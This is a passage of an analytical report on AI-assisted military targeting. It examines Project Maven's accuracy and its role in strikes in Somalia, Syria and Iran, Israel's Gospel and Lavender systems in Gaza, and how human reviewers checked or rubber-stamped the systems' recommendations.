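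An official told Manson of a similar rise, saying the technology had taken the US from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to as many as 5,000 once the system included language models. The Verge presents these as targets the military can hit. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes them as targets the system can process. That description fits the Iran campaign better, because US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but 11,000 in total after about a month, or roughly 350 a day.

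If the system can process 5,000 targets a day and forces strike 350, the supply of proposed targets does not limit the campaign. Commanders could then examine each proposal for longer, at least for buildings and other fixed targets, and discard the doubtful ones. A launcher may drive away during a longer examination. The saving in staff also makes longer examinations harder, because a cell of 20 has fewer people to do them.

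### How often Maven is right

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%.

Other figures vary just as widely. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the results that Manson's book gives for the first models. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, compares two countries.

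| Models and conditions | Reported result |
|---|---|
| First models, unfamiliar terrain | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| Models used in Afghanistan | 70% success |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% success |
| Pentagon data published in 2024, overall | About 60% correct |
| The same data, bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% correct |

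The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The Somali figure is the share of the software's marks that were wrong, while the 60% is the share of objects that it identified correctly. A program could mark very few objects, be right nearly every time and still miss most of the objects present. Manson also says that the models have improved over the years, so results published in 2024 are a poor guide to the system's performance in 2026.

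The dependence on local conditions is likely to last longer. In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, models trained on deserts could not recognise tanks in snow. The Americans gathered new satellite images of Russian equipment, including the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. *Point, click, destroy* notes that one model may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. An accuracy rate therefore applies to a particular landscape and season. A new war may begin in conditions where nobody has measured the models' accuracy, and a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets on its first day leaves little time to measure it.

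The 84% measures how well analysts identify objects, not how well reviewers check marks that software has already made. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude from 60% and 84% that people will correct most of the machine's mistakes. If 400 out of 1,000 marks were wrong, reviewers who caught 84% of the errors would let 64 through. If they caught only 13%, like the students who followed wrong arrows in the headset experiment, they would let 348 through. A commander cannot tell from the software's accuracy alone which number is closer to the truth.

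### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to rely on it. As possible targets appeared on his screen, he found himself rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he had little insight into why the machine had flagged them.

His clicking resembles automation bias, but he may have agreed with the system so often because he had learned from experience that it was usually correct. His limited view of the basis for the system's output is more worrying than his speed, because it made errors harder to notice, no matter how slowly he worked.

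Commanders mostly reply that people keep the final decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the retired general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, stresses the disadvantage of not using the software. He says his staff often left information unexamined because they had too few analysts.

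Votel's point is strong, because unexamined footage may contain evidence that a target is civilian. Cooper and Deptula answer a different concern. The targeter did make a decision each time he clicked, but he had little to make it with. Not all commanders expect people to keep their present role. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

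People who built Maven argue that it will make fewer mistakes than humans do. One important member of the team, who had seen US forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But in Pentagon tests published in 2024, the machine was worse than humans at identifying objects. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus answers that software can spot civilians whom people would miss, but he accepts that its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

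Supporters also argue that a digital system leaves a record, so headquarters can follow what units do and investigators can audit the data afterwards. This would be an advantage over telephone calls and slides. However, Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian harm, reports that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. Airwars and The Independent had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. If investigators cannot tell whether software contributed to a strike, they cannot use that strike to measure how often the software leads people to make mistakes.

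### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three men were in a vehicle about 300 metres away. Barakat, the only one of them to survive, later told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends were driving him home after a day's work at an olive press.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes what happened next, based on a disclosure in Manson's book. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the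 results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, so a test would count the detection as an especially good success. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterwards, when people had to establish who was in the vehicle and whether it threatened the raid. They could not learn either from a label such as "vehicle". A commander with troops on the ground would also have had strong reasons to treat an unexpected vehicle as a threat and little time to watch it.

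Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than his own description, in which software found the vehicle and a commander decided to attack it. But without Maven's detection, the three men might well have driven past unnoticed. In the Somali raid, the software found a hidden person who might have endangered US troops. Finding what people had missed could protect soldiers, but it could also expose civilians to attack if people misidentified what the software had found.

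Kraus writes that Maven gave no assistance in the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. People misidentified the target mainly through their own reading of video. A Maven team member later claimed that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Better software might have drawn attention to civilians near the target, but it would have needed to do more than mark people and vehicles to correct a mistaken belief about what someone was doing. At Barisha a machine found the vehicle and people judged it, while in Kabul people did both. Replacing the machine with human observers would therefore not have removed the hardest part of the task, which is to work out from above what people on the ground intend.

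### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Individual strikes cannot show whether Maven changed the overall risk to civilians. In November 2026, Shabibi and Airwars compared alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
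|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

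The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weak. The share rose from one in seven to just over one in five, or from about 9 of 64 strikes to about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in four. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because one attack that kills many people can change it.

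The rules for strikes also changed. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* describes how the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016. Looser rules could have raised the number of strikes and the danger of each one even without new software.

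The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in the four years under Joe Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though Maven was spreading through the US military then. The number of strikes seems to depend much more on the president's policy than on whether the military has Maven. Maven may still have helped forces make use of looser rules by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes.

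The date of Maven's arrival is also weak evidence of which strikes used it. Operators in Somalia initially stopped using the software, and some of the later deaths had other explanations. On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. They had accepted a lift in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how members of a US task force watched live video of the truck and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. They mistook the woman and child for a man. The strike came after Maven's arrival, but in this account people made the error while watching the video themselves.

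Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. His statement that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported. However, the Somali figures cannot rule out a reduction, since the software might have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. A fairer analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The military holds any records that could make this possible, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided as still classified.

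## Gospel and Lavender: Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two decision-support systems to help find targets in Gaza. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects. Lavender deals with people and, according to officers who used it, rates how likely each person is to be a militant. Rating people is harder than marking trucks on video, because membership in an armed group is not visible on camera. The IDF confirms that both tools exist but disputes most of what the officers say about Lavender.

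### What each system produces

The research institute IEMed (2025) describes Gospel and Lavender as aids for combining intelligence into profiles of possible targets, which people analyse before any strike. Elizabeth Dwoskin gave the fullest description of Gospel in a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Israeli intelligence keeps intercepted messages, satellite pictures and other material in a shared database called "the pool", which hundreds of algorithms search. One algorithm scanned thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Gospel combines the algorithms' estimates and gives analysts the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets.

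Gospel's suggestions can also depend on judgements about people. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, reports that Gospel recommends attacks on homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. Wrongly suspecting someone can therefore lead Gospel to recommend an attack on the building where they live.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Israeli forces attacked about half of those, according to Business Insider. In November 2023 the IDF announced that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in a few weeks. Dwoskin writes that Gospel helped with these, but Business Insider credits the whole Targeting Directorate, so the figure does not show how many began as Gospel suggestions.

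Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of its text. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalists that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. The program had learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in everyone else. Dwoskin's sources also described a score, and said it could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number. Civilians who flee bombing also change addresses and phone numbers often, so such changes probably became less informative once the war began.

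*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. A program of this kind learns from a list of known members of the group it is meant to find and a much larger set of people whose status is unrecorded. It has no list of confirmed civilians, so its developers need a separate check to measure how often it flags the wrong people. The list of known members may also contain errors. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in this list. The program would then treat the way such people communicate as a sign of militancy.

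### How a rating became a strike

In earlier wars the IDF reserved attacks on family homes for senior commanders. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and learn when he was at home. After 7 October, according to the Lavender investigation, the IDF extended this practice to every member of Hamas's military wing. Staff could not do this work by hand for tens of thousands of people, so the change in policy created much of the demand for automation.

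The officers described a process with five steps:

1. Lavender rated people, and staff set the rating above which a person became a potential target.
2. An officer reviewed each flagged person.
3. Staff entered the names they had accepted into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a man entered his family's home.
4. They compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a limit set in advance, and chose a weapon.
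5. The air force bombed the house, usually at night.

One senior officer, whom the journalists call B., said most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones. If a militant gave his phone to his son or brother, the system could identify the new user as the militant and track him to his home. In other cases, nobody checked in real time whether the intended target was in the house, and the bomb fell while he was elsewhere.

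Dwoskin describes a similar weakness in the estimates of civilian harm. One unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula:

occupancy = people now in the district ÷ people who normally live there

The unit estimated how many people were in a district from the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower. If the estimate was 25% or less of the normal population, the program showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the phone-based estimate is 2,000, or 20%, which is green. If half of the people there are children without phones or adults whose batteries are flat, the true figure is 4,000, or 40%. The district average is also a poor guide to the number of people in one building, which might be full. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the IDF used in Gaza and found that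 they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official told Dwoskin that even the people who wrote the reports may not have known. Internal audits had found that some of the language software misunderstood Arabic slang and was less accurate than a human officer, but a commander who did not know that a finding came from software had no reason to ask about these problems.

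### 37,000 names, one error in ten and 20 seconds

The officers in the Lavender investigation said that the army used Lavender as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and judged that 90% had links to Hamas, after which the army gave sweeping approval for its use. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat a flag much like an order, and they were not required to ask why the program had made it or to look at the raw intelligence.

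B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a flagged woman was almost certainly a mistake, but the check could not protect a civilian man who was flagged by mistake.

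Four of the six officers said Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people. According to B., this was the length of the list at its peak, not the number of people the IDF attacked or killed. The number changed with the rating threshold. B. said that when targets ran short, his superiors shouted for more and staff attacked people with lower ratings. With a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the program began to propose police officers and civil defence workers.

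Lavender's error rate was probably higher than 10% when its list peaked at 37,000 people, so 3,700 is not a safe estimate of how many of them were innocent. The 10% figure comes from one sample at one threshold. If that sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. A more serious problem is that a 10% error rate would mean 33,300 people on the longest list were correctly identified, while +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate of only about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. That could be true only if Lavender had found nearly every member of Hamas and several thousand from Islamic Jihad, or if the checkers counted people with loose ties as correct.

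Outsiders cannot verify these accounts, because the officers are anonymous and the IDF has not released the sample. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while others said the approval to rely on Lavender came around the end of that period and the list grew for weeks afterwards. Some of the testimony supports the use of Lavender. One officer defended relying on it on the grounds that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time, and B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

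### The IDF's account

The IDF (2024) says neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. A trained analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Each strike also requires a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

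In its answer to the Guardian, which had received the findings about Lavender before publication, the IDF went further and called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied that the database was a list of people it could attack, and denied using any artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

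Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said earlier. The Lavender investigation quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who led a military data science and AI centre. He described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and applied a threshold, and said that the military had used it in 2021. He did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions, but the lecture is evidence from an identifiable official that the military had software for predicting who was dangerous. Similarly, the IDF said in November 2023 that Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, but in 2024 it said that the tools could not generate targets on their own. These two statements may be consistent if a Gospel suggestion becomes a "target" only after an analyst accepts it, much as Maven's "points of interest"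 became targets only after a formal decision.

The two accounts differ partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if units ignored the directives or commanders relaxed them. Even then, the claim that analysts explored each suggestion thoroughly would be false for the cases B. described. The IDF could support its position by publishing how long reviews took and how many proposals analysts rejected, but its account gives neither figure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute, says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

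### Whether the 20-second reviews happened

Two years later, Kahn and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The footnote cites only Dwoskin's investigation.

Dwoskin reports that analysts spent between three minutes and five hours reviewing a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender, at least nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. But she does not say that the earlier reports were wrong, and some of her evidence supports them. One person told her that at certain times the only corroboration the military required was that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Two people said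 that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war.

The different times may describe different work. B.'s 20 seconds covered only the check of the person's sex, and an examination of the likely civilian harm followed. Dwoskin's range covers buildings as well as people, and a senior commander's file presumably took longer to review than a junior fighter's. Twenty seconds was probably not the usual time for every target throughout the war, but the available evidence does not rule out reviews that short. Some of Dwoskin's anonymous sources may also have spoken to +972 Magazine, so the two investigations may not be fully independent.

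The second half of the footnote is better supported, including by the Lavender investigation, in which officers describe superiors who approved an error rate and staff who moved the threshold. It is consistent with the first reports, because commanders who have already accepted that one flag in ten will be wrong have little reason to allow time for long reviews.

In the Lavender investigation, one of the six officers said the army permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. Dwoskin later cited soldiers' testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which give about 15, and a New York Times report that gives 20. A former IDF legal adviser told her that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. In September 2026 the documentary *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the army's methods, won a prize at the Venice film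 festival. The film is a continuation of the Lavender reporting rather than a separate check on it, because one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote that investigation.

### Screening a million people

As with the launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a program that looks accurate can wrongly flag many people when the ones it is meant to find are rare. Suppose it screens 1,000,000 adults, 2% of them militants, and flags 90% of the militants and 1% of everyone else.

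- Militants flagged: 20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000
- Others flagged: 980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800
- Share of flags that are right: 18,000/27,800 ≈ 65%

If 2% of people are militants, about a third of the flags are wrong, because there are 49 times as many other people as militants. The 2% assumption is realistic, since about 30,000 Hamas members among 2.3 million residents would be 1.3% of the population and a larger share of the adults.

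In this example, 90% is the share of militants whom the program finds, whereas the 90% that the officers reported is the share of flagged people who had links to Hamas. To reach the officers' figure while finding 18,000 militants, the program could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the 980,000 other people, or about 0.2%.

Lowering the threshold quickly adds errors to the list. Suppose it raises the share of militants flagged from 90% to 95%, and the share of other people flagged from 1% to 3%. The list grows by 20,600 people, but only 1,000 of them, or about 5%, are militants. An officer who still believes the earlier accuracy figure would greatly overestimate how many of the added people are militants.

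How much a reviewer improves the original list depends on the evidence available. The table assumes that all the militants are men and that the wrong flags are split equally between men and women. The reviewer who sees the same data as the program confirms every militant and catches one wrong flag in ten. The reviewer with independent evidence catches nine wrong flags in ten but fails to confirm one militant in ten.

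| Reviewer | Militants confirmed | Others confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Checks only sex | 18,000 | 4,900 | 79% |
| Sees the same data | 18,000 | 8,820 | 67% |
| Has independent evidence | 16,200 | 980 | 94% |

The sex check can reject wrongly flagged women but not wrongly flagged men, so its apparent success benefits only women. The program was trained mostly on data about men, so most of the people it wrongly flags would probably be men too. If nine in ten were men, the sex check would leave 8,820 wrong flags, as many as the reviewer who studies the same data would.

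Requiring independent evidence cuts the wrong flags by 90%, but each review takes longer and 1,800 militants are left unconfirmed. A commander who wants as many targets as possible may see that as a loss. Choosing between the rows of the table is therefore partly a decision about how many civilians to endanger to reach more militants, and an individual reviewer is not usually free to make it.

### Over-reliance or orders

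An officer who approves a wrongly flagged target after 20 seconds may be showing automation bias. But the officer may instead understand the machine accurately, knowing that one flag in ten is wrong, and approve the target because the institution has accepted that error rate. The question is then whether the institution may accept such a rate, given the legal duty to verify targets.

Much of the testimony suggests that the problem lay with the army as an institution. Officers said that they knew the error rate, that their superiors had approved relying on Lavender, and that the army treated mistakes "statistically". The limits on civilian deaths and the two-source rule were also policy. The National (2024) quotes David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who argued that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because machines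 were malfunctioning. Experts in law and AI warfare likewise told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions.

Staffing figures also suggest that the 20-second reviews reflected a choice about priorities as well as a shortage of people. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. If all of them had worked 12 hours a day on nothing but Lavender's list, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about ten days. But they had other work, and more time helps only if there is more evidence to consult.

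There are signs of individual over-reliance too. B. said that officers at first made fuller checks but stopped doing so after seeing that the system was usually right. This fits Warden and colleagues' observation that people often catch fewer errors from a more reliable machine. The untrained soldiers in the Gaza division may also have believed that a high score was proof. Another officer, acting on his own initiative rather than on a specific order or out of blind trust in a machine, added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made.

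The two explanations can also reinforce each other. In B.'s account, the protocol changed as the officers' trust grew. Once it no longer required them to look at the raw intelligence, they were unlikely to discover that the program's accuracy had changed, for example after someone lowered the threshold. Numerical limits may make it easier to rely on the program without checking, because an officer can meet a limit without making the judgement it stands for. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that decision-support systems extend an older military habit of turning legal and ethical judgements into such limits, for example a maximum number of civilian deaths.

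Military records could separate the explanations better than more interviews could.

| Evidence | Expected from individual over-reliance | Expected from institutional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | They required a full check, and officers skipped it | They allowed officers to skip it |
| Length of reviews | A gradual fall as officers saw more correct flags | A sudden fall when the approval took effect |
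| Officers under the same orders | Large differences between them | Similar behaviour |
| Test with planted errors, ample time and independent evidence | Officers still approve many errors | Officers reject most errors |

The test in the last row is the most informative because it removes the orders and time pressure, leaving only the officer's trust in the machine. The experiments on aircraft identification and drone strikes came closest to this test, but none involved Lavender or the people who worked with it.

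All of these comparisons depend on a reliable record of who was killed. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a hostile second-hand source from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, cites a later +972 article as reporting that the IDF recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. If so, the records would count every wrong flag as correct, and even the IDF could not use them to measure how often Lavender was wrong.

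## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. US target records listed the building as part of a military compound, although it had been a school for years. The dispute about AI is mostly about what happened later, when staff moved the old record through the Maven Smart System and into the first day's strikes.

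The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets. Satellite images and video are independent evidence of the site's history and the type of weapon used, but they cannot show what staff saw on their screens or why commanders approved the target.

### A school listed as a military site

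The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. Satellite images show how the school was separated from the compound. Besides the Los Angeles Times, three accounts give dates for the separation: Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

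| Date | Evidence of the building's use |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children are playing in the yard |

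The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a separate digital tool that wasn't linked to MIDB, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

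Other sites had this problem too. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies. MIDB's planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

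Reports differ on how old the evidence was. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of a CNN report, puts the age of the data on the Guard Corps site at more than ten years. The data would then date from about the time the fence went up, or earlier, and an analyst who opened the file might have found no sign of a school. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it should have shown the football pitch and the painted walls, which were already visible in 2018, and people probably missed them or did not look. Both reports could be correct if the written entry was older than the picture filed with it.

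### How the site reached the first day's list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard Corps's navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the strike. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

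On this account, people had classified the site as a base years earlier, and Maven helped turn that classification into a recommendation. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reports that on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The available evidence suggests that software influenced the nomination but not the original identification. Officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets across the campaign, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Nobody has explained publicly why this site ranked high enough to be struck on the first day.

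The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's work as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account connects Claude to the Minab record.

Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish in time. According to Harici, they started with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for hitting the enemy, since a launcher's recorded position goes out of date faster than a building's. But it protects civilians poorly, because a building's use can change while its coordinates remain correct.

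Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well the targets fit an operation's aims. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, staff did much of this in several minutes with Maven. That figure is for preparing the lists and does not show how long anyone spent on the evidence about the school. The same officials said the order for a huge opening attack had also left less time to finalise targets.

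No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site. These specialists map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's from ten people to one. The staff shortage was only part of the reason, because planners had also decided not to involve the team. The officials do not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist who looked at recent images probably would have noticed the playground, but one who began from the same database entry might have mapped the civilians around the target without questioning the target itself.

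Human Rights Watch (2026) lists other safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting, which is optional under US rules. According to The Decoder, one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

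### The attack and the dead

The first strikes in the area came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week, when the school was in session. When the windows of a nearby preschool shattered, its teacher told her pupils to get under their desks, then led the five- and six-year-olds out to the street while the school burned behind them, according to interviews by Drop Site News described in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

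The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports at least three. More than one hit makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation. Just Security notes that video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval base on the same day, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. US warships launch these missiles at coordinates prepared in advance. Combat identification can let an aircrew notice a mistake, but it offered little protection here because a launch crew on a ship cannot see the building.

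Counts of the dead vary. Minab's prosecutor recorded 156, including 120 pupils aged 7 to 12 and 26 teachers, according to Tehran Times. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died, citing Iranian state media. Tehran Times gives 168 as the total killed, so the count of children may be a mislabelled total. The prosecutor's list of pupils killed has 73 boys and 47 girls, although early reports described a girls' school.

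### The unpublished inquiry

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and an official gave the Associated Press (2026) a similar account. President Donald Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have done it. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and had traced the target coordinates to officers at Centcom who used outdated DIA data.

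The military then opened a formal investigation that would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Centcom led it and submitted findings to Centcom in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the delay that followed occurred because the mistakes went back years and officials wanted to examine their causes further.

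Centcom also gave only a few officers access to the interviews, according to CNN's sources, although commanders who were still ordering strikes might have learned from them. By early July nobody had ordered the fuller stage of post-strike assessment, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the available intelligence. One source said that stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims about them.

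The officials who described the formal inquiry to Bloomberg blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. They said that old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI made the problem worse. Their account carries more weight than second-hand comment because they took part directly in the investigation. However, they said they could share only some of the information, and readers cannot compare their summary with the report.

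In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also called for its release. No official release was known by early December 2026.

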